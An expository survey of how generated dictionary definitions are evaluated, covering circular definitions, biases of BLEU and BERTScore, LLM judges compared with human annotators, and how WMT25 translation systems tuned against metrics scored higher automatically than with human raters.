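Any measure of similarity in meaning, however good, is likely to reward circular definitions. "The state of being obsolescent" means almost exactly what "obsolescence" means, and so does a correct reference definition, so a metric that measured meaning perfectly would give the circular definition a very high score. But readers can't understand the circular definition unless they already know the word, and comparing meanings can't detect this. Better embeddings could therefore make the problem worse.

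Several studies show that embeddings respond strongly to shared words. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, modelled each metric's score for a pair of sentences as a weighted sum:

score = α · meaning + β · syntax + γ · shared words + δ · word forms + error

Human ratings supplied the values for meaning. On translations, the weight for shared words ranged from 0.24 to 0.64 across metrics, and the weight for meaning from 0.19 to 0.48. Shared words dominated in BERTScore and MoverScore. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) likewise found that BERTScore is less sensitive to small errors when the output resembles the reference in wording or style.

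Newer embedding models still have this problem. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave models a sentence, a paraphrase, and a third sentence that used many of the same words but meant something else. A model passed if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer together than either was to the third. Two recent embedding models were nearly perfect when the third sentence differed in a name, but struggled when it differed only in an attribute such as colour or in who did what to whom. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined the activity inside nine language models and found more overlap between two uses of the same word in different senses than between synonyms.

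None of this is direct evidence about circular definitions, because these experiments test words that two texts have in common, while "obsolescent" and "obsolete" are different words from one family. Kaster and colleagues' "word forms" don't cover such pairs either, because they reflect shared grammar, such as two verbs both being in the past tense, and not a shared stem.

The 800 annotated definitions provide a more direct test, and they don't support the idea that embedding-based metrics give circular definitions higher scores. Segonne and Mickus compared several metrics on definitions with and without a pattern, and found no significant difference in BERTScore. Only chrF and TER differed significantly, by small amounts, and they don't report which kind of definition those metrics favoured. A proper test would compare BERTScores for circular and non-circular definitions that have the same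 headword and reference and are otherwise alike.

### Higher scores and more circular definitions

Even a neutral metric's score can rise while definitions become more circular. This happened in *Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages*, in which Kazakouskaya, Mickus and Siewert (2025) took models that wrote definitions in Russian, Norwegian or English and trained them further on 1 to 100 per cent of about 40,000 Belarusian definitions.

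A native speaker then rated the output for 77 words, 27 of which are spelled the same as a Russian word. The circularity scale has three levels. A definition is fully circular if it contains the headword or one of its inflected forms, as when the model defined the word for a book cover as "the same as" that word. It is partly circular if it contains only a derived form, for example if it explains the verb "to debut" as starting a career and making a debut. Otherwise, it is not circular.

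The metric scores in the table are averages of three training runs that started from the Russian model.

| Share of the training data | 1% | 3% | 10% | 31% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not circular | 52% | 35% | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Partly circular | 22% | 32% | 36% | 36% | 35% |
| Fully circular | 26% | 33% | 31% | 15% | 11% |
| BLEU | 8.4 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| BERTScore | 69.7 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 72.9 |
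| chrF++ | 14.0 | 17.0 | 18.4 | 20.4 | 23.0 |

From 1 to 3 per cent of the data, all three metrics rose, but the share of non-circular definitions fell by 17 points. With more data, the metrics kept rising and the share recovered. Someone who saw only the metric scores would assume steady improvement and miss the rise and fall in circularity.

The paper doesn't name the base model whose definitions the speaker rated. It was probably the Russian one, because the discussion mentions Russian words left over in the output. The conclusion doesn't depend on which model it was, since BLEU, BERTScore and chrF++ rose by 1 to 3 per cent with all three base models.

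The higher scores may still have been justified. Kazakouskaya and colleagues note that many of the non-circular definitions produced with 1 per cent of the data were wrong. The speaker's average score for informativeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 at 1 per cent to 0.60 with all the data. A model that repeats the headword instead of giving a wrong meaning has arguably improved, because its definitions don't mislead readers, even if they teach them nothing. The sample is also small. If each percentage comes from 77 definitions, a drop of 17 points is only about twice its standard error.

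Fedorova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained three models to define new senses of Russian words, first on about 6,500 examples and then on 180,000, most of them from Wiktionary. The larger set raised the BERTScore of all three models, but also the share of definitions that contained the headword, from 15.5 to 18.4 per cent, 15.6 to 26.8 and 10.6 to 19.9. In Finnish, where the extra data came from a different kind of dictionary than the test definitions, the share barely changed. The researchers also found that Russian models trained on the smaller set added labels such as "colloquial" far too often, which raised their BLEU scores because such labels are common in the references.

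Kazakouskaya and colleagues also compared the metrics with the speaker's ratings of single definitions. Informativeness had a Spearman correlation of 0.13 with BLEU, 0.26 with BERTScore and 0.40 with chrF++. No metric's correlation with fluency exceeded 0.14. chrF++ may have done better on informativeness because it gives credit for related word forms, although this could also reward circular definitions. Belarusian has many endings, which hurts metrics that match whole words, and a related form is often a legitimate part of a definition. The study doesn't report how any metric correlates with circularity.

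These correlations come from one speaker's ratings, so nobody can tell how closely a second speaker would have agreed. The speaker also rated the definitions on fixed scales rather than ranking them blind. No published study appears to have ranked definitions blind and reported how the circular ones fared, so we don't know how much readers mind a circular definition when they have an alternative. The closest is the original experiment by Noraset and colleagues, in which six people ranked four definitions for each of 50 words, in random order. Dictionary definitions had the best average rank, 1.64, and the best model's came second at 2.41. If about one generated definition in twenty was circular, as in the error analysis, the participants ranked only about five circular definitions, and the paper doesn't analyse these separately.

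### When a related word helps the reader

Dictionaries often define derived words using related ones. Wiktionary defines "obsolescence" using "obsolete", and Kazakouskaya and colleagues point out that people who write definitions also reuse related forms. Defining every derived word without using related words would make a dictionary much longer, and a reader who knows "mathematics" needs only a few words to understand "mathematical".

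The models of Noraset and colleagues show that avoiding the related word can make a definition worse. One version without access to spelling defined "mathematical" as "of or pertaining to the science". After the researchers added a component that reads the headword's letters, the definition became "of or relating to the science of mathematics", which is partly circular but clearly better. The component also raised the average BLEU score slightly, from 27.0 to 27.6.

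A related word helps if the reader knows it or can easily look it up. Wiktionary's definition of "obsolescence" uses "obsolete", which is more common, and goes on to explain it. The model's definition has the same form but uses "obsolescent", which is no easier than the headword, so it fails most readers. The same applies to new words. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Korean speakers work out unfamiliar words from their parts. "Danmato", for example, comes from the words for "sweet" and "tomato". A definition can usefully name those parts because the reader already knows them, but repeating "danmato" doesn't help.

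For the definition to work, the related word must also have kept its meaning. One Belarusian verb means to act as the banker in a card game, and the model defined it as "to join a bank". The spelling pointed to the right word family but the wrong meaning. A reader who doesn't know the verb would have no reason to doubt this definition, so it is worse than a fully circular one, which is at least visibly incomplete.

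Every dictionary is circular when taken as a whole. *Self reference in word definitions* (2011) traced which words define which others and found loops throughout, where following the definitions eventually leads back to the starting word. Such loops are unavoidable if a dictionary has a finite number of words and defines all of them. Models that repeat the headword in a definition are sometimes defended on these grounds. But a reader who follows a loop in a dictionary meets new words along the way and can stop at the first familiar one, which a definition that repeats its own headword does not allow.

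### Ways to catch circular definitions

The easiest remedy is a program that checks the output for forms of the headword. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "tables" becomes "table", and looks for a match. Fedorova and colleagues automatically checked all their test definitions for the headword, but had people check only about 30 per language for fluency and meaning. A check that looks only for the exact spelling will miss inflected forms, which are very common in Russian and Finnish, and the reported share of definitions that repeat the headword will be too low.

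Partly circular definitions are harder to detect, because a program needs either a list of word families or a rough rule, such as flagging any word that starts with the same letters as the headword. A rule based on the first four letters would wrongly connect "corner" with "corn" and miss the link between "depth" and "deep". A rule based on the first six would catch "obsolescent", but it would also flag Wiktionary's "obsolete", because the rule doesn't check whether the rest of a definition explains the related word.

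Researchers who check a model's definitions for repetition should run the same check on the dictionary's own definitions. Suppose it flags 20 per cent of the dictionary's definitions and 50 per cent of the model's for the same words. The 20 per cent is roughly what lexicographers consider acceptable, so the 30-point difference is a better sign of trouble than the 50 per cent alone. Definitions that repeat the full headword can be counted as faults without this comparison, except in a few cases such as fixed phrases.

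Passing the check doesn't make a definition good, as the wrong but non-circular Belarusian definitions show. If a developer selected outputs by this check alone, the model could pass by replacing the headword with "something". Circularity is therefore best reported separately, next to a measure of whether the definition is correct.

*KoNeoBench* shows what happens when circularity is only a small part of a total. An LLM judge gives each definition up to 10 points, and non-circularity is worth one of them, so a definition that repeats the headword but has no other fault gets 9. With an example sentence in the prompt, GPT-5.4 averaged 8.69 and GPT-4.1 averaged 8.47. If GPT-4.1 had repeated the headword in 22 more definitions out of every 100, that alone would account for the gap, but the totals can't show whether it did. Lee and colleagues also report scores by criterion, which is more informative.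 (*Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026), on learner's dictionaries, uses separate criteria as well.)

Unlike the Belarusian rule, the judge's rule for circularity also counts close synonyms of the headword, so "extirpation" would fail as a definition of "eradication", although a dictionary uses it. A lexicographer scored 250 of the definitions by the same rules, and the totals had a correlation of 0.71 with the judge's. The totals combine all the criteria, so this doesn't show how well the two agreed on circularity. The prompts also told the models not to repeat the headword, which is an easy precaution but doesn't rule out related forms.

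A more demanding remedy is to test whether someone can guess the headword from the definition. In one version of this test, the reverse dictionary task, a model ranks words by how well they fit a given definition. Noraset and colleagues used it to compare models on definitions written by people, but it could also grade generated definitions. Because a circular definition gives the answer away, the organisers would first have to mask every form of the headword. This would turn "a kurkul" into "a ____" and "the state or condition of being obsolescent" into "the state or condition of being ____", and no one could guess either word. "The process of going out of use" has nothing to mask, and a good guesser might well think of "obsolescence".

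The test would be too strict for some good definitions. The masked definition "of or pertaining to the science of ____" fits "astronomical" as well as "mathematical", although the full definition helps anyone who knows what mathematics is. "A narrow stream of water" fits "brook" as well as "creek", so guessing a near-synonym should earn some credit. In experiments by Noraset and colleagues, the best model ranked the right word first for only 31 per cent of the dictionary definitions and in the top ten for 61 per cent. Today's models would do much better, but a failed guess would still be weak evidence against a single definition. It is safer to compare several definitions of the same word and see which one leads the most guessers to it.

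Unlike the intended reader, a guesser also already knows the word. A test closer to real use would have people who don't know the word read the definition and then choose the sentence that uses the word correctly. The word would not need to be masked in the definition. "A kurkul" would not help them choose, but "of or pertaining to the science of mathematics" would help those who know the word "mathematics".

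## Dictionary definitions judged by metrics, a language model and people

In a 2026 test on Japanese words, GPT-5.5 agreed with human annotators about the quality of definitions more closely than the annotators agreed with one another. BLEU and BERTScore did far worse. Ide and colleagues ran the test in *Towards Automated Lexicography* to find a repeatable way to grade definitions for learner's dictionaries, which explain words in simple vocabulary. But the annotators and GPT-5.5 were checking senses against the same references, under rules that don't mention circular definitions. Studies that asked people more directly what they thought of a definition had less clear-cut results.

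### Grading the definitions of 96 Japanese words

Ide and colleagues gave a model a headword, its part of speech and its pronunciation, and asked for every sense that most Japanese speakers would know. These lists are hard to grade because good dictionaries divide meanings differently. For example, one English learner's dictionary has a single definition of "money" and another has several.

One of the researchers wrote reference definitions for 325 headwords, using a vocabulary limited to about 16,000 words, nearly all chosen for their frequency in YouTube subtitles. A professional lexicographer who had worked on a major Japanese dictionary then corrected the definitions. To test the judge, the team sampled 100 of the headwords and had GPT-4o define them. Four native speakers with a background in language technology scored each word's definitions from 0 to 100 on four criteria.

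Suppose the reference definitions for "bank" are "an organisation that provides financial services" and "the side of a river". A model writes "a business that looks after money", "a company that lends money" and "the edge of a river".

| Criterion | What the score measures | Score for "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the generated definitions whose sense the references cover | 3/3 = 100 |
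| Recall | Share of the references whose sense the generated definitions cover | 2/2 = 100 |
| Sense specificity | Share of senses left after merging generated definitions that overlap | 2/3 = 67 |
| Guideline compliance | Share of the generated definitions that follow a style guide | 3/3 = 100 |

The overall score is the average, here 92. The model loses points for dividing one sense into two, but only on one criterion.

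After the first 15 words, the researchers gave the annotators feedback to correct misunderstandings. They removed four headwords because the annotators reported faults in the reference definitions, such as omitting a common meaning of the word. They also dropped one of the four annotators as an outlier, because that person's overall scores agreed least with the others'.

### What a judge above the human figure shows

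The table gives Kendall's τ. The researchers calculated BLEU in two ways and BERTScore in six. Some versions joined all of a word's definitions into one text, and others matched each definition with its closest counterpart.

| Compared with an annotator | Overall | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.24 to 0.31 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.11 |
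| BERTScore | 0.11 to 0.33 | −0.11 to 0.16 | −0.07 to 0.19 | 0.16 to 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.556 | 0.483 | 0.256 | 0.468 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.674 | 0.563 | 0.539 | 0.468 | 0.919 |
| Another annotator | 0.577 | 0.533 | 0.465 | 0.532 | 0.838 |

If there were no ties, GPT-5.5 would put two words' definitions in the same order as an annotator about 84 times in 100. A second annotator would do so 79 times and BLEU 62 to 66 times. (The two language models have identical figures for specificity and for compliance. They may have given the same scores, or the published table may contain an error.)

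The comparison is fair in that every figure is an average over single annotators, so the judge didn't benefit from being compared with a smoother group average. But the sample is only 96 words, which gives a single τ of about 0.6 a standard error of between 0.04 and 0.11 by the usual approximations. The gap between 0.674 and 0.577 could be partly chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. GPT-5.5 was also the better of two judges tried on the same words, which slightly inflates its result.

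If the gap is real, the most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes fewer random mistakes than people do. That is useful in a judge, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better than people at deciding what makes a good definition, because nobody asked the annotators to decide that. They had the same rubric, style guide and references as GPT-5.5, and mostly decided whether two definitions covered the same sense.

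The annotators used the same references as the judge but noticed that four were faulty. The researchers calculated agreement without those words, so the result doesn't reflect the annotators' advantage. The judge's instructions are to compare definitions with the references, not to question them. If the references for the other 150 words in the test set are faulty at the same rate, about six words are affected, and the judge may mark correct definitions of them as wrong.

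Dropping the outlier probably raised the human figure, which made it harder for the judge to beat. But it also left three people who understood the rules in much the same way. The paper doesn't report how well GPT-5.5 agreed with the fourth person.

Ide and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU and BERTScore were at a disadvantage, because neither was designed for these criteria. Each produced one score, which was used for all four, and neither had access to the style guide. The comparison still matters because BLEU is the standard metric in this field, and a reader learns almost nothing from a BLEU score alone about whether the definitions cover the right senses.

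BLEU did best on sense specificity, even though that criterion doesn't involve the references. List length may explain this. A model that writes five definitions where the reference has two is more likely to repeat itself, and the extra words also lower its BLEU score.

The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to grade definitions from four models and from Wiktionary. With five sample entries in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92 for precision, and Wiktionary scored 72. Wiktionary lists 3.6 senses per word on average, while the references list only 1.7 because they leave out senses that most speakers don't know. Rare but genuine senses therefore count as errors, so the score doesn't mean that 28 per cent of Wiktionary's definitions are wrong. The annotators had scored only GPT-4o's definitions, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 grades Wiktionary as people would.

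### Would these criteria catch a circular definition?

None of the four criteria covers repeating the headword. Suppose a model defines "kurkul", which has one sense, as "a kurkul". The definition gets 100 for specificity, because a single definition can't overlap with another. It probably gets 100 for compliance too, since graders must ignore content under that rubric. The style guide allows any word or phrase with the same meaning as the headword, which includes the headword itself.

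Precision and recall depend on whether the grader thinks "a kurkul" describes the sense in the reference. One grader might accept it because it is true, and another might reject it because it explains nothing, so the overall score is 100 or 50, depending on the grader. Ide and colleagues intend very vague definitions to score lower on precision, but this isn't in the rubric. Even 50 is generous, and it is the lowest overall score any of the three annotators gave in the test.

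The vocabulary limit doesn't keep headwords out of their own definitions either, because many are probably among the 16,000 permitted words. The researchers also have a program that prompts a model to replace difficult words one at a time, but the prompt doesn't forbid the headword as a replacement. The paper doesn't report how often any model repeated a headword. Today's models may rarely do so, but these scores wouldn't detect it.

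### Asking people directly

In Lew's experiment, ChatGPT wrote entries for 15 English verbs in the style of COBUILD, a learner's dictionary that defines words in full sentences. *ChatGPT as a lexicographer* (Lew, 2023) reports that four experts rated ChatGPT's definitions about as highly as COBUILD's, but its example sentences and whole entries lower. This experiment had the clearest blinding, because the experts saw the entries in random order and didn't learn which were ChatGPT's until they had finished. They rated each part on a five-point scale (Lew, 2024, *Generative Transformers versus dictionaries, with particular focus on English phrasal verbs*).

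Two of the experts had worked on the original COBUILD and may have recognised its style. ChatGPT's examples were also easy to spot because they followed one pattern, in which a coach encouraged a team, a teacher encouraged a student or a parent encouraged a child. Lexical Computing's *The end of lexicography* (2023) likewise describes definitions as ChatGPT's strongest feature and its examples as appalling. But the lexicographer Michael Rundell took part in both evaluations, so they are not independent. With only 15 verbs and four experts, Lew could easily have missed a modest difference in definition quality.

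COBUILD also shows why a ban on the headword can't apply to every dictionary. One of its definitions begins "If you approve of someone or something" and then explains that you like and admire them. The first half repeats the verb to show how people use it, and the second half gives the meaning. A program that looks for the headword would flag this definition even though it is clear. For dictionaries in this style, the program should check only the second half.

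In *Tähenduste seletamine leksikograafias*, Tuulik, Vainik and colleagues (2025) asked 21 lexicographers in Estonia to rate explanations of 60 words by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no human text for comparison. The two models' explanations appeared side by side in random order, and the lexicographers rated each one separately without ranking them. The lexicographers knew that a model had written every text. In describing their method, the researchers don't mention whether the models' names were hidden.

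The lexicographers' ratings depended heavily on what they were asked. Tuulik and colleagues report that the lexicographers judged the meanings correct in 56 per cent of cases and partly correct in another 33 per cent, but found 83 per cent of the explanations very or somewhat useful for their work. An incomplete explanation can still be a good first draft for an expert, but not for a learner who can't complete it. The models often merged senses, and each gave fewer meanings than the institute's dictionary for 34 of the 60 words. In the Japanese study, by contrast, the models tended to list more senses than the references.

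*Multilingual Definition Modeling* (Marrese-Taylor, Shimomoto and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings in five languages for two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Native speakers rated definitions for 200 words in each language on a scale from 1 to 5. They could see the dictionary's definitions, which they also rated, so they knew which text was the reference. English and German had only one rater each. The BLEU scores in the table are out of 100.

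| Language | Dictionary, rating | Llama 2, rating | Mistral, rating | Llama 2, BLEU | Mistral, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.71 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| French | 4.97 | 2.72 | 2.13 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Spanish | 4.57 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| German | 3.83 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Portuguese | 2.97 | 1.81 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Mistral's Portuguese definitions had the highest BLEU score in the table but the lowest human rating. Differences between languages can distort that comparison, but even within Portuguese, BLEU, BERTScore and COMET were all higher for Mistral, while people preferred Llama 2. In the other four languages, all three metrics were higher for the model that people preferred. In English, people rated Llama 2's definitions almost as highly as the dictionary's, although Llama 2's BLEU score was only 3.9.

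An earlier pilot, *Zero-shot Definition Modelling for Portuguese* by Marrese-Taylor, Shimomoto and Reid, suggests what went wrong in Portuguese. It compared prompts with and without five sample entries from the dictionary. The samples raised Mistral's BLEU score from 0.14 to 3.03, but one native speaker's average rating of its definitions fell from 2.20 to 1.48. The samples probably helped Mistral imitate the dictionary's style but not get the meaning right. Llama 2 improved on both measures with the samples.

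The pilot reports that COMET matched this speaker's ratings well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. But the researchers had picked the 50 definitions with the highest COMET scores and the 50 with the lowest for each model and prompt, which makes a high correlation much easier to reach. Among the top 50 alone, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.62, and among the bottom 50 it was never above 0.18. COMET could separate very bad definitions from better ones, but it was usually little help in ranking definitions of similar quality.

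The 2025 study's rating scale is the only one here that explicitly penalises circular definitions. A definition that contains only the word itself gets the lowest grade, the same as a completely wrong one. The scale doesn't mention definitions such as "the state of being obsolescent", which add a few words around a related form of the word being defined.

Only one of these studies asked people to choose between definitions. Chen and Zhao (2022), in *A Unified Model for Reverse Dictionary and Definition Modelling*, compared a standard model with a new one that also learned to find a word from its definition. Two annotators chose between the models' outputs, which were shuffled. When they saw the headword, they preferred the new model's definition 50 times and the standard model's 25 times. When they saw a reference definition instead, they preferred the new model's 42 times and the standard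 model's 32 times. Each comparison had 80 cases, and in the remaining ones the two models wrote the same definition. The first result would be very unlikely if the annotators had no preference, but the second could easily be chance. The new model also had the higher BLEU score, 3.0 against 2.4.

In the second condition, the annotators had the same information that a metric uses when it compares output with a reference. They didn't see the headword, so they couldn't catch circular definitions that repeated it.

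| Study | Were the judges blind? | Ranked or rated? | Human-written texts judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lew | Yes, though style may have given the source away | Rated, 1 to 5 | Yes |
| Tuulik and colleagues | Random order, but all knew the texts were by models | Rated on three questions | No |
| Marrese-Taylor and colleagues | No, they could see which text was the dictionary's | Rated, 1 to 5 | Yes |
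| Chen and Zhao | Shuffled order | Chose one of two | No |

None of the four combines a blind ranking with human-written definitions, which Noraset and colleagues did in 2017. Ratings measure absolute quality better than preferences do, but only if raters use the scale the same way.

Raters who rank definitions in a similar order often don't give them the same grades, and a high rate of identical grades can come with a low rank correlation (τ). On the Portuguese dictionary's definitions, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues found a τ of 0.92 between raters, who gave the same grade only 36 per cent of the time. They put the definitions in nearly the same order, but some evidently graded more harshly than others. On the French dictionary's definitions, raters gave the same grade 97 per cent of the time, but τ was only 0.13. Almost every definition got a 5, so there was hardly any order to agree on.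 A low τ can therefore mean that the texts were equally good rather than that the raters were careless.

### Would other people give the same verdict?

*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu et al., 2025) repeated a 2022 human evaluation with new annotators and the same 300 texts. It was part of a programme for rerunning published evaluations, and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz et al., 2025) summarises that programme. The texts defined 50 scientific terms rather than ordinary dictionary words. Three systems had each written two definitions of every term, one technical and one for general readers. Two annotators marked whether each definition contained a factual error, and the table shows the share that both marked as wrong.

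| System | Original evaluation | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The system with the fewest errors in the original evaluation had the most in the repeat. Florescu and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.5 between the two evaluations, which means little with only three systems, since half of all possible orders would give −0.5 or lower. The gap between the best and worst systems is more informative. It was 51 points in the original and 6 in the repeat, and a 6-point gap could easily be chance with 100 definitions per system. Someone who read only the repeat would conclude that the three systems were about equally inaccurate.

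The annotators may explain part of this. In the original, members of the research team did the marking, and they had introduced the SVM reranker themselves. In the repeat, two doctoral students in psychology marked definitions from medicine, physics and other fields, with help from internet searches. The original team may have been lenient towards their own system, or the students may have been unable to tell good scientific definitions from bad ones. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

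Knowledge of the subject did improve agreement on whether a definition contained an error. Two medical students reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 on the medical definitions, and two physics experts reached 0.79 on a small set of 42, compared with 0.47 for the psychology students and 0.59 in the original. The psychology students agreed much less on how serious the errors were, at 0.13.

Judgements of fluency were more stable. Florescu and colleagues describe two earlier repeats of the same 2022 evaluation that looked only at fluency, and both found a similar pattern across the systems to the original. Any fluent reader can judge whether a sentence reads well, without the specialist knowledge needed to judge whether a definition of a medical term is accurate.

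It is hard to judge whether a definition gives the right facts, even for ordinary words, which should be easier than scientific terms because most native speakers know them. Segonne and Mickus's two annotators had low agreement on this. GPT-5.5's agreement of 0.674 with the Japanese annotators comes from one small group, who had all received the same feedback, so it may not hold for other people. To test this, a second group would have to score the same 96 words without the first group's feedback, and preferably without the references for some of the words.

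## Systems scored by the evaluator that shaped them

A second group of annotators can check the first group's verdict because the two groups work independently. An automatic evaluator loses that independence if developers have already used it to improve the system it is scoring. Circular evaluation means scoring a system with an evaluator that helped build it or choose its outputs, or with a close relative of that evaluator. This can inflate the scores of any kind of text.

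At WMT25, the 2025 WMT competition, the organisers published both an automatic and a human ranking. One system came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs, but when people scored the translations, it was the best machine system for only one pair.

### Using a metric to choose a translation

A language model can write many different translations of the same passage because it picks each word partly at random. Developers can generate a pool of candidates and submit the one that a metric scores highest.

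Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the candidate that is most similar, on average, to all the others. It treats the other candidates as stand-ins for the reference, which the system doesn't have. For n candidates and a metric m, the score of candidate y is

score(y) = 1/(n − 1) · Σ m(y, y′)

where the sum covers every other candidate y′. Suppose a model writes four versions of a sentence, and the metric is simply the share of words that two versions have in common.

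| Candidate | Average similarity to the other three |
|---|---|
| The shop closes at six | 0.60 |
| The shop shuts at six | 0.53 |
| The store closes at six | 0.53 |
| Closing time is six o'clock | 0.20 |

The method keeps the first version. It rejects the last, which is just as accurate, because its wording is unusual. MBR decoding avoids mistakes that only one candidate makes, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. If most of the candidate definitions of "kurkul" were "a kurkul", it would choose that circular definition.

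Re-ranking by quality estimation is simpler. A quality-estimation model scores a translation using only the source text, so the developers score each candidate separately and keep the best. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the Kaze-MT system, which generated 512 candidates for each passage. Three quality-estimation models scored them, and the system combined their rankings to choose one.

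Language models can also choose which output to submit. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had LLM judges compare every pair of candidate translations and submitted the one with the most votes. Ten candidates would need 45 comparisons.

All these methods can improve translations, but they usually raise the metric's score by more than they raise quality. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 20 candidates will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average score, partly because it is better and partly because its error happens to be favourable. The expected split is

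gain in quality = r² · gain in score

where r is the correlation between score and quality among candidates for the same passage. If r is 0.5, only a quarter of the gain is real. A larger test set doesn't help, because the method selects favourable errors on every passage and they don't cancel out. An evaluator with unrelated errors would register only the real quarter. A close relative of the first evaluator shares some of its errors, so it would register more than that.

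### The two rankings of WMT25

The organisers published their automatic ranking, AutoRank, in August 2025. It averaged scores from two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, and three trained metrics, MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. For Bhojpuri and Maasai it used only chrF++. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that the results might favour systems that use MBR decoding or re-ranking, and said that the human ranking would replace them.

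The table shows nine of the 18 machine systems that people scored for English–Japanese. The rankings exclude the human translation, which people scored highest.

| System | Use of an evaluator to build it or choose outputs | Place in AutoRank | Place by human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Rewards during training | 1 | 7 |
| In2x | MBR decoding | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None listed | 3 | 1 |
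| GPT-4.1 | None listed | 4 | 5 |
| Wenyiil | MBR decoding and quality estimation | 5 | 4 |
| KIKIS | Re-ranking by a reasoning model | 6 | 13 (tied) |
| Algharb | MBR decoding and quality estimation | 7 | 2 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR decoding | 8 | 6 |
| Mistral-Medium | None listed | 10 | 3 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, came first by automatic score in 15 language pairs. In those pairs, its median rank by human score was fourth among the machine systems, and it came first only in English–Korean, where it was statistically tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was still very good for its size, and Kocmi and colleagues name it the best of the small open systems.

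The fall is more likely to come from Shy-hunyuan-MT's training than from MBR decoding. The training rewarded translations that scored well with two evaluators. One was XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the XCOMET model in AutoRank. The other was DeepSeek V3 with GEMBA, the prompt that AutoRank used for its two LLM judges. The conclusion of the findings links the fall to MBR decoding, but the list of systems doesn't mention that method for Shy-hunyuan-MT.

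The same pattern appears in the averages across the 14 language pairs for which AutoRank used trained metrics and LLM judges. The 13 systems listed as using MBR decoding, quality estimation or similar re-ranking fell by an average of 1.9 places between the automatic and human rankings. The two systems trained with metric rewards, Shy-hunyuan-MT and Google's GemTrans, fell by an average of 2.0 places. The general models and online services that the organisers added for comparison rose by an average of 1.8 places. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since one system can only fall if another moves up.

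These averages don't prove that using metrics caused the falls. The models that rose were mostly large general-purpose ones, and people may have liked their translations for reasons that the metrics don't measure. The 2025 UvA-MT system, listed only as fine-tuned on synthetic data, also fell by an average of 2.4 places. Algharb rose in most pairs, although it used both MBR decoding and a re-ranker. Its developers had trained their own re-ranker, whose errors may have had less in common with those of AutoRank's metrics.

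Egyptian Arabic accounts for part of the pattern. Human evaluators scored AutoRank's top three systems for that language below 4 out of 100, but gave 77 to GPT-4.1, which was tenth among the machine systems in AutoRank. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that most quality-estimation metrics would miss. Without this language pair, the average falls and the average rise are all about 1.5 places.

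Laniqo, which used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, is the clearest example of evaluators disagreeing. For English–Italian, it had the highest XCOMET score of all systems and tied for third on MetricX. Among the 18 systems that people scored, it ranked 15th according to both GPT-4.1 and Command A, and last according to people. The summary of Laniqo's methods doesn't name the metrics it used, but these results are what one would expect if those metrics were related to XCOMET and MetricX.

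CommandA-WMT allows a closer comparison because it is a version of Command A tuned for translation, and people scored both. It chose among 20 candidates by MBR decoding with MetricX. AutoRank placed it above the original model in all seven language pairs where both had human scores and AutoRank did not rely on chrF++ alone. People also scored it higher in five of them. Its advantage was 2.3 points out of 100 in three of those pairs and 6.2 in English–Czech. Much of the improvement was therefore real, though some of it may come from extra training and step-by-step reasoning.

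In the other two pairs, people preferred the original model. For Czech–German, MetricX gave CommandA-WMT the best score of any system, while people ranked it eighth among the machines and scored it 1.2 points below the original. For Egyptian Arabic, people scored it 34.6 and the original 74.0. A metric that ignores dialect does not reward a system for continuing to write in one, so the tuning may have made this problem worse.

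### A search experiment with one evaluator in two roles

The WMT25 systems differed in many ways besides their use of metrics. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of that use by adding the same evaluator to every system. Its experiment concerns search results rather than generated text, but there too an evaluator chooses the output and then scores it.

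One study used 60 search systems from a 2024 competition. Human assessors and an LLM evaluator called Umbrela had both graded documents for relevance to each query. The study compared how the systems ranked under each set of grades, then reordered every system's results by Umbrela's grades and compared the rankings again.

| | Original systems | Re-ranked with Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ between Umbrela and people | 0.84 | 0.63 |
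| Pairs of systems on which they disagreed | About 8% | 18% |

Among the top 20 re-ranked systems, disagreement between Umbrela and people more than doubled, to about 28 per cent of pairs of systems (τ = 0.44). This matters because new research usually has to beat the best existing systems.

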